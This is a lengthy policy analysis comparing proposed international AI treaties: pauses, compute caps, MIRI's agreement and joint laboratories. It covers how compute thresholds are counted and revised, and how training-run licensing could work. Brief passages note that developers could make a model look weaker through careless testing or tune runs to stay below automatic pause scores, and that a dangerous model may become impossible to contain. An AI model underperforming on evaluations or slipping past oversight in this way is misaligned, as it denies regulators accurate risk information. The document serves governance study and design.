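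This would require the institutes to do much more than test models. In Belfield's description, they evaluate models and share the results, while regulators decide whether a model may be deployed. Any government whose institute lacked the legal power to order a pause would have to grant it. The treaty would also have to specify who could order which developers to pause. If each institute could pause only the developers in its own country, the American institute would decide about nearly all the leading Western models. If the network could decide by vote, a company in California might have to stop even if its own government opposed the decision. Only the second arrangement would give power to an international body. The treaty would also need to add China, which was not among the ten countries that agreed with the EU in 2024 to form the existing network.

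It is harder to know when a risk is unacceptable. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can alter the result. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes might not be able to either, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. He wants tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with access to a model could do the practical work.

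Until such tests exist, the treaty's strength depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, they will rarely be able to order a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. With current methods, a strict reading of that requirement could stop every model above the threshold, making the conditional treaty work much like a ban.

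### Banning the largest training runs

A ban would avoid the need to judge each model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains), regardless of training compute.

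States would enforce the ban at first. They would disclose where large concentrations of advanced chips are, test emergency plans for halting a training run, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. They would also promise to negotiate an international agency that would verify compliance, research how to control powerful AI, and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Miotti chose a cap because he believes companies know the danger but cannot stop racing on their own.

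This ban covers the possession and use of models as well as their development, so it is wider than the words "compute cap" suggest. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the limit. States would have to switch off GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since. They would also have to outlaw copies of large models whose weights are already public, although they could never find every copy. The draft is less complete about institutions, so states would accept the ban before they knew how the agency that could change or lift it would make decisions.

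*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the institutions in much more detail. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

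Two organs would run the agreement:

- The Executive Council would consist of the United States and China at first and could admit others. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections at short notice, and appoint the director-general of the technical body. It would act only by consensus.
- The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor permitted training runs, test models and keep a list of approved training techniques. It could order a pause in a run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. Either Council member could veto its decisions.

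The director-general could act alone to change the compute thresholds or the limits on research if delay would create a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A French or Indian laboratory planning a medium-sized run would need permission from inspectors of two foreign powers, and its own government would have no vote on the Council.

The agreement restricts research as well as hardware because better methods let developers do the same work with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could complete the smaller run in about a week, and the agreement leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. A cap on compute would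 lose much of its effect unless the technical body kept lowering it or the research slowed down.

States would therefore ban or control work on methods that greatly increase general capabilities, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread across many sites. Medical diagnosis and other specialised uses would remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A government would still have to decide which of those people's ideas are dangerous, sometimes before anyone had tested them. Monitoring a data centre requires much less judgement about what people may think and publish.

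The remedies go far beyond refusing permission. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its facilities with cyber or military force. The Council would review whether the force had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI prefers this to uncoordinated attacks by frightened governments, but the agreement could authorise force against a country that never signed it.

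The argument for these restrictions is that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce an uncontrollable system, so governments should stop well before that point. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower, or who expects warning signs, has little reason to accept such a heavy restriction. When Scher and colleagues published the agreement in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will for it did not exist. MIRI therefore suggests starting gradually, with secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs. The two governments announced an incident channel in September that resembles the proposed secure channels, but the announcement did not include notice of training runs.

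### Building the models jointly

Some proposals would have governments build frontier models together instead of regulating the companies that build them. These proposals differ most in whether anyone else could still build frontier models.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Its members would enforce a moratorium everywhere else. Scholefield and colleagues put the moratorium's threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, citing a related paper by Miotti and Wasil. The aim is to end the race between developers and do the dangerous work at one secure site, without giving up advanced AI for good.

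Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would add an upper limit. Only a joint laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. The upper limit would keep the laboratory from becoming the most dangerous developer.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is a better model for governing advanced AI than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because advanced AI will have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat began in 1964 under American leadership and let other countries invest in the system and share in its benefits, with votes tied to their investment. Hadshar and MacAskill regard it as proof that states can jointly build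 a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Its founders wanted a single global system, so a close copy for AI would require members to promise not to build serious rivals.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources that cannot match the United States or China on their own, pool money, computing power and researchers to build their own advanced models. This would reduce their dependence on American companies, a concern that became much more urgent after Washington's order to Anthropic in June. But the partners would gain no authority over OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, and the project might add another competitor to the race.

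Exclusive development is a much wider power than a veto. Suppose ten companies each propose two models. A body with a veto can block any or all of the twenty, but it cannot add another. An exclusive developer decides which models exist, what they learn from, which requests they refuse, who may use them and at what price. It also needs a veto over everyone else to keep its monopoly.

The exclusive developer also judges its own work. A regulator examines somebody else's claims, but the staff of a joint laboratory would assess a model on which they had spent years, and no outside developer could check their results on a comparable system. The arrangement would also be hard to unwind. Companies could carry on working if states abolished a body with only a veto, but if states abolished the sole developer, they would have to decide who received the weights, and no other organisation would have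 recent experience of handling such models.

The difference between a veto and the power to direct what a company builds shrinks if the regulator can attach any condition it likes to an approval. It could refuse one version after another until the company built what the regulator wanted. A treaty meant to grant only a veto should therefore list the conditions the regulator may impose.

### The designs compared

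| Design | Power | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certify states | Regulation below the agreed standard | The organisation, under a mixed board | Members ban imports and may stop chip exports |
| Belfield | Inspect projects and assess states' compliance | Failure to follow safeguards | The agency on compliance, exporting states on chips | No large sales of advanced chips |
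| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit developers and pause development | Compute above a threshold, then unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes | Development pauses |
| Miotti | Ban large models and regulate smaller ones | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²¹ for regulation | States, with a later agency adjusting the thresholds | National enforcement and reports to the Security Council |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large runs, approve medium ones and restrict research | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²² for approval; listed research | The United States and China, with a technical body | Refusal, pause, sanctions or, at the extreme, force |
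| Multinational AGI Consortium | Build the most capable models alone | 10²⁴ FLOP | The consortium's members | A ban on all other developers |
| Intelsat-style project | Build and own models jointly | Members' decision to invest | The investing members | Depends on any promise not to build rivals |
| Bridge-power blueprint | Build models jointly, without authority over others | Decision to take part | The participating governments | None against outsiders |

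### A test of narrowness

A body with few powers can still be very intrusive. How narrow it is depends on how many actors its decisions affect, how much discretion it has, whether it can widen its own remit, and whether its decisions can later be reversed. Reversibility has to be assessed for approvals as well as refusals, because a regulator can lift a wrongful pause but cannot undo the publication of weights it should have blocked.

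The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose would make formal decisions about fewer than 200 states and none about companies, although its trade penalties could hurt exporters with no connection to frontier AI. It would have considerable discretion, since two honest auditors could disagree about whether a country enforces its rules well enough. The proposal begins with threats to public safety but could extend to problems such as algorithmic bias once states agreed. The treaty would have to reserve that decision to the states, because the body's remit could grow if its board could add standards by itself. The body could easily restore a certificate it had withdrawn, but the country might not win back all the customers it had lost.

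The pause power that Scholefield and colleagues propose would apply to perhaps a dozen developers if the threshold stayed near the frontier. But the institutes would have more discretion than in any other regulatory design discussed here, because there is no agreed measure of "unacceptable" risk. If they could also lower the threshold, they could bring in hundreds of smaller developers without a new treaty. A pause is easy to lift, but a company that had lost six months to a competitor might never catch up.

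The MIRI agreement is the broadest of the three, although its central rule, a training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, is the simplest and leaves almost no room for interpretation. The technical body would have far more discretion over the list of approved techniques, exceptions to the ban and the limits of forbidden research. Its rules would affect chip manufacturers, thousands of researchers and everyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The director-general could widen the restrictions for 30 days, and the Council could then make them permanent with the consent of only two governments. States could later lift a ban on training or research and recover some of the lost progress, but they could not undo a military strike on a data centre.

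## Setting and revising the compute threshold

Most designs that restrict training use a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, to determine which developers need permission. This threshold goes out of date quickly.

### Counting the operations

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. Developers know a run's compute in advance, so they are unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident. Few companies own enough chips for a large run, and inspectors can check the compute a developer reports against its hardware. Compute also provides a clear legal criterion. A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that a rule covering only some models needs clear criteria, because a qualitative test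 with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

A regulator can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For a dense model, which uses every parameter (weight) to process every token (a short piece of text), the estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

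A treaty has to specify which parameters count, because many newer models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues quote. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too much.

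The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the speed each chip achieves. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations a second, but a large training run may achieve only 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At this speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so 1,000 chips would need almost eight years and 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

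MIRI's conversions assume that chips run at their full rated speed. It calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip they would take nearly five years. The time needed to reach 10²² FLOP would rise from a week to 18 days. Inspectors should probably still use the rated speed, since it gives the maximum computation a cluster could have done.

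Developers can also change the count by using less precise numbers. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation would still count as one.

### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴ and 10²²

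MIRI set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and its approval requirement at 10²² FLOP, though it says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. "Scaling laws" relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but that error does not show which dangerous tasks the model can do. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

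MIRI also thinks that frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, partly because companies have said they cannot rule out that their models help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore set the ban threshold a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which it considers dangerous in this sense. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. The margin allows for algorithms improving during the one or two years MIRI expects before an agreement takes effect.

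The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. States could not stop people from using the published models, but might stop them from making large changes to those models.

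A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000. MIRI gave little weight to this advantage, and concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

Readers raised two objections when MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong. One said governments would find the ban hard to accept because its threshold is far below those in existing laws, although this reader suspected that legislators had chosen those thresholds for political reasons. Another thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day at full speed, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing such a limit. MIRI relies on its research restrictions to keep anyone from finding methods that efficient. If somebody already has them,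 a threshold of 10²² FLOP would give no warning of their use.

### Levels in laws and other proposals

Existing laws set higher thresholds. The European Union presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Illinois adopted a law with the same scope and definitions in July (Dunne, 2026). South Korea's science ministry also gave 10²⁶ in a notice about the decree for its AI law (Cooley, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

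| Threshold (FLOP) | Hardware at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per H100 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 16 chips for 18 days | MIRI's approval requirement |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips for 29 days | MIRI's ban |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips for 29 days | EU law |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 chips for 29 days | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million chips for 29 days | Two of the proposed bans below |

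These laws use their thresholds to trigger duties such as risk management and incident reporting, and none of them bans a training run for being too large. Legislators can set a reporting threshold wherever the extra information is worth the paperwork, but a threshold for a ban has to be below the point where danger might begin, so the two are not directly comparable.

The compute thresholds for proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Scher and colleagues would ban training from 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues from 10²⁵. Miotti and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in separate proposals, would regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it from 10²⁷. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have started regulating at 10²¹ FLOP.

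Miotti would also limit a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. A cluster running at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one running at Aguirre's about 116 days. A speed limit therefore gives inspectors time to notice an illegal run before it finishes.

American politicians and companies are already arguing about where to set the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP and said the rule would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more cautiously that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the compute used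 for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

A law meant to cover only the frontier has to raise its threshold as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites advice to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. But a treaty meant to prevent developers from reaching a particular capability has to lower its threshold as they learn to do the same work with less compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold and efficiency triples each year, two thresholds that start equal will differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years. Negotiators therefore have to agree on the threshold's purpose before they can agree on how to revise it.

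### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it improves with better methods and data. For a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the table shows when a developer could reach it with less compute than MIRI's monitoring threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
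|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 10× | 10²¹ | 2.0 |
| 20× | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 |

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's central estimate: every 8.4 months, developers needed only half as much compute to match an earlier model's performance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper compares this with an estimate of 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), which is based on the falling price of running open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

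Most estimates from newer models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, and about ninefold (range 3 to 40) for the models with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

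The highest figures are hard to believe as long-term rates. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year for three years, a single H100 could match in about three hours a training run that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of these estimates also depend on only a handful of models, and developers can tune a model to do well on the benchmarks used to measure it. But even at the low end of the range, a fixed treaty threshold would lose most of its effect within several years.

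Algorithmic progress may not continue at past rates under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If progress depends this much on scale, a cap would slow it by keeping runs small. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times below MIRI's ban. AI systems that automate research could also speed up progress.

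Developers also differ at any given time in how much compute they need. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one company can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one company would need 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that another could train with 1.6 × 10²². A threshold low enough to stop the second company from training that model would also stop the first from training much weaker ones.

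Cheaper hardware lets more people reach a given FLOP count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. If training also became three times as efficient each year, the price of a million-dollar run would fall to about $17,000 in three years. Many more people could then afford one, and inspectors would have far more clusters to watch.

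### What the count can miss

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the software adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token and looks much like ordinary use. Producing 10 trillion tokens of attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model would alone take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the limit in MIRI's ban. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, and a treaty should say explicitly that discarded attempts count. California adds up the compute from initial training, fine-tuning and later modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) explains.

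Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Before New York amended its law, the text also covered smaller models distilled from large ones. The MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing frontier models, so developers could distill them into models that need far less training compute than the threshold. A distilled model rarely surpasses the original by much, so this gap in coverage matters less for a treaty against superintelligence than for one meant to keep existing dangerous capabilities from spreading.

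A developer can also use more compute when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below the threshold match one above it, although many current techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. It suggests covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, whose later training lets them benefit from heavy use of compute at run time.

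None of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes duties based on compute used at run time. This may matter less than it seems, because Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that dangerous amounts of run-time compute might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But a few chips are enough to run a model without extra reasoning, so monitoring large clusters would no longer be a safeguard once somebody had trained a model that was dangerous when run that way.

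### Capability as the trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds, under which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts their frameworks with laws that use compute as a proxy. A capability threshold such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" does not need revision when training becomes more efficient. It also covers distilled models and models whose ability comes from long reasoning.

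But a developer may cross such a threshold without knowing it, and can make a model look weaker by testing it carelessly. The threshold's wording can also make the power to act almost unusable. Under a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer's loss of control. A government would struggle to prove that such harm was imminent.

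The better trigger depends on whether the body controls training or release. A body that approves training runs has to use compute, since there is no model to test yet. A body that can stop a release can test the finished model, so it could use compute only to decide which models to test. It would also need some way to cover small but dangerous models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can designate models below its threshold. That covers more cases but gives officials more discretion, which states may be reluctant to grant an international body.

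### Who may move the threshold

Proposals differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, according to Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold becomes twice as high as it should be in less than eight months, and if efficiency grows tenfold each year, this happens in less than four. Annual meetings would therefore be too infrequent unless states set the threshold low enough to last until the next meeting.

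The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for changing its numbers without a new round of ratification. Article 2(9) works as follows:

1. The parties assess the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence at least every four years, with the help of expert panels.
2. On the basis of an assessment, they can consider further cuts in the production or use of a listed substance, with new amounts and dates. They can also correct the figures for how much a listed substance harms the ozone layer or warms the climate.
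3. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
4. The parties try to reach consensus. As a last resort, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
5. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the official notice unless the decision says otherwise.

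The original protocol required a 50% cut in the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They have reached such decisions by consensus, but a government that held out knew the others could outvote it.

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol applies only to substances already on the treaty's lists. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A similar AI treaty could lower its threshold by vote but would need an amendment to start counting compute used at run time. The Montreal timetable would also be slow for AI, because its two six-month periods add up to a year. At the lowest of the common estimates, the threshold would be three times too high after that year.

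The UN drug conventions are faster and let a smaller group decide. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose controls on a substance. The WHO assesses the substance's potential for abuse and harm and recommends a schedule, which is a list with its own controls. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 elected states, then votes on the recommendation by simple majority. Its decision binds each party as soon as the party receives notice. A party has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, and the decision stays in force meanwhile. The Commission can also impose provisional controls before the WHO finishes its assessment. In December 2020, the Commission removed cannabis from the strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention.

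The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances gives states more protection against new listings. The WHO's findings are decisive on medical and scientific questions, but the Commission can also weigh economic and social factors. A new listing needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 votes, and takes effect after 180 days. During that time, a state can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, though it must still apply a minimum set. It can also ask for a review. The convention covered many products of Western drug companies, so a listing could cost industrial countries more, and their negotiators wanted more protection.

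States seem willing to accept binding technical changes when they can work out in advance how much they could lose from a vote. Under both sets of treaties, the purpose stays fixed and an expert assessment comes before the decision. The Montreal Protocol also protects each main group of countries from being outvoted by the other, and substitutes for CFCs made deeper cuts affordable. An AI treaty could offer similar protection by limiting each change. For example, it might let a two-thirds vote cut the threshold by at most a factor of five a year, and never below 10²³ FLOP. The United States and China could then calculate their worst case before they signed. However, if efficiency rose tenfold a year, these limits would prevent the threshold from falling fast enough to keep up.

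Another option is to write the cuts into the treaty, so that the threshold falls by a fixed factor each year unless the parties vote to stop. States would consent to the whole schedule when they joined. Regular measurements could show whether the schedule was too fast or too slow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of initial training compute, and how those scores changed over time. Its sampling method recovers nearly the same result with about 20% of the testing effort, so a small secretariat could repeat the measurements often. Raising the threshold should require a larger majority than lowering it, because states can undo an excessive cut but cannot reliably delete every copy of a model trained under a looser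 limit.

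## Approving training runs in advance

A body that licenses training runs has to judge them from the developer's plans, security and forecasts. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the most detailed procedure. It is designed for a hypothetical American agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new types of aircraft, but most of its steps would also suit an international body.

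Regulators in other industries usually license the finished product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that licensing deployment alone may be inadequate for AI models that could cause large-scale harm, and suggests licensing development as well. If only deployment required a licence, a thief could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally, before any regulator had looked at it.

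### From application to expiry

Under *Certified Safe*, the developer describes the model's design and training data, the number of operations training will take, and the timetable. It also forecasts the model's capabilities at several points during training and sets out its safety measures and the security of every site that will hold the model. A regulator needs most of this to judge the risk. But competitors would want the design, and an international secretariat employs citizens of rival states. National regulators could keep the full file and pass on only the amount of compute, the sites, the security measures and the forecasts. The international body would then have to trust the national regulators about the rest, which allies might accept but the United States and China probably would not.

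A licence could also cover a developer instead of a single run. This would suit conditions that apply to the whole company, such as a register of safety incidents, and would save paperwork. However, the body would learn little from it about a run that differed greatly from the company's earlier ones. The body could check each company and its data centres once a year, and then review only what was new in each run.

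Belfield suggests that developers submit a safety case for the risk assessment, as operators of nuclear power plants do. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Outside auditors could review it so that a small secretariat could handle more cases, but auditors chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. The forecasts are the weakest part, because some abilities appear suddenly during training. *Certified Safe* therefore requires a range for each forecast and gives developers a reason to be accurate, because a forecast that is too high commits them to expensive security and one that is too low can lead to a pause.

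The deadline for a decision matters because frontier training usually takes only several months. A 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. After 1962 it had 180 days, and it can take up to 30 days to review a proposed clinical trial. A 180-day review could last longer than the training run. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days, though the real cost would be lower because developers would normally find other work for the chips. But a very short deadline would push an overworked body towards approving everything or refusing whatever it had not understood. A reasonable start would be 30 days for a run similar to earlier ones and 90 for an unfamiliar design, with a rule for what happens if the body misses the deadline.

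Conditions can be the same for everyone or specific to a run. Standard conditions are quicker to apply and harder to use against a disfavoured company, but they may not fit a new design. Aviation regulators use both, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the normal code. A condition can also amount to a ban if no company can meet it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If a body had required the fifth level, meant to withstand the most capable states, nobody could have trained a frontier model.

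During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test against the forecasts. If they test each time the total compute used doubles, a 100-day run has tests on about days 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100. The last two tests are then 50 days apart, during the period when the model is most capable. *Certified Safe* mentions running tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often. The developer can test fastest because it knows the model best, but it benefits from results that let the run continue. The body should therefore choose the tests and repeat some of them itself.

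If the results fall outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise its forecasts, and the board overseeing the licence may require more security. The board can also suspend the run, for example if the model matches the best existing models after only a third of its training and seems likely to improve much further. An automatic pause at an agreed test score would be quick and hard to call biased, but developers could learn to keep just below that score. A pause at the board's discretion can deal with surprises, but each decision to pause would invite political pressure. The developer can resume from a checkpoint after a suspension, so it loses time but not completed work. The suspension also has to cover use and copying of the checkpoints, since a model may be dangerous before its training is complete.

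The licence should expire when the developer has used the approved number of operations or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The date matters because, if efficiency triples each year, a developer that waits two years can do with the approved compute what would originally have taken nine times as much. A developer whose data centre is late would have to renew the licence, but the body could approve the renewal quickly if the plans had not changed.

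### How many applications, and how many staff

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have passed that level. That is about 15 to 25 a year since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the total under three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train large models. The last two columns below are estimates derived from those totals.

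| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by start of 2027 | By start of 2030 | New models per year, 2027–2029 | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 17 | 65 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 68 | 255 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 149 | 560 |

The staff figures assume that six people spend three months reviewing each application and three people spend four months following the run. That is 30 person-months, or two and a half years of work for one person. Managers, lawyers, security staff and interpreters might add another 50%, so the body would need nearly four employees for each run it handles per year. These figures are guesses. A body that relied on national regulators for the first review would need far fewer people.

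The projection probably understates the caseload. Epoch AI counts each base model once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed from V3, are a single entry. A licensing body might need to approve the later training separately. It would also receive applications for runs that fail or produce models their developers never announce.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring the same workload about a year and a half sooner, since the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. MIRI's agreement, which requires approval from 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴, would involve many more models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP in 2025, and no more than about 100 of those were above 10²⁴. The agreement would therefore have required approval for more than 200 of them, plus any models between 10²² and 10²³.

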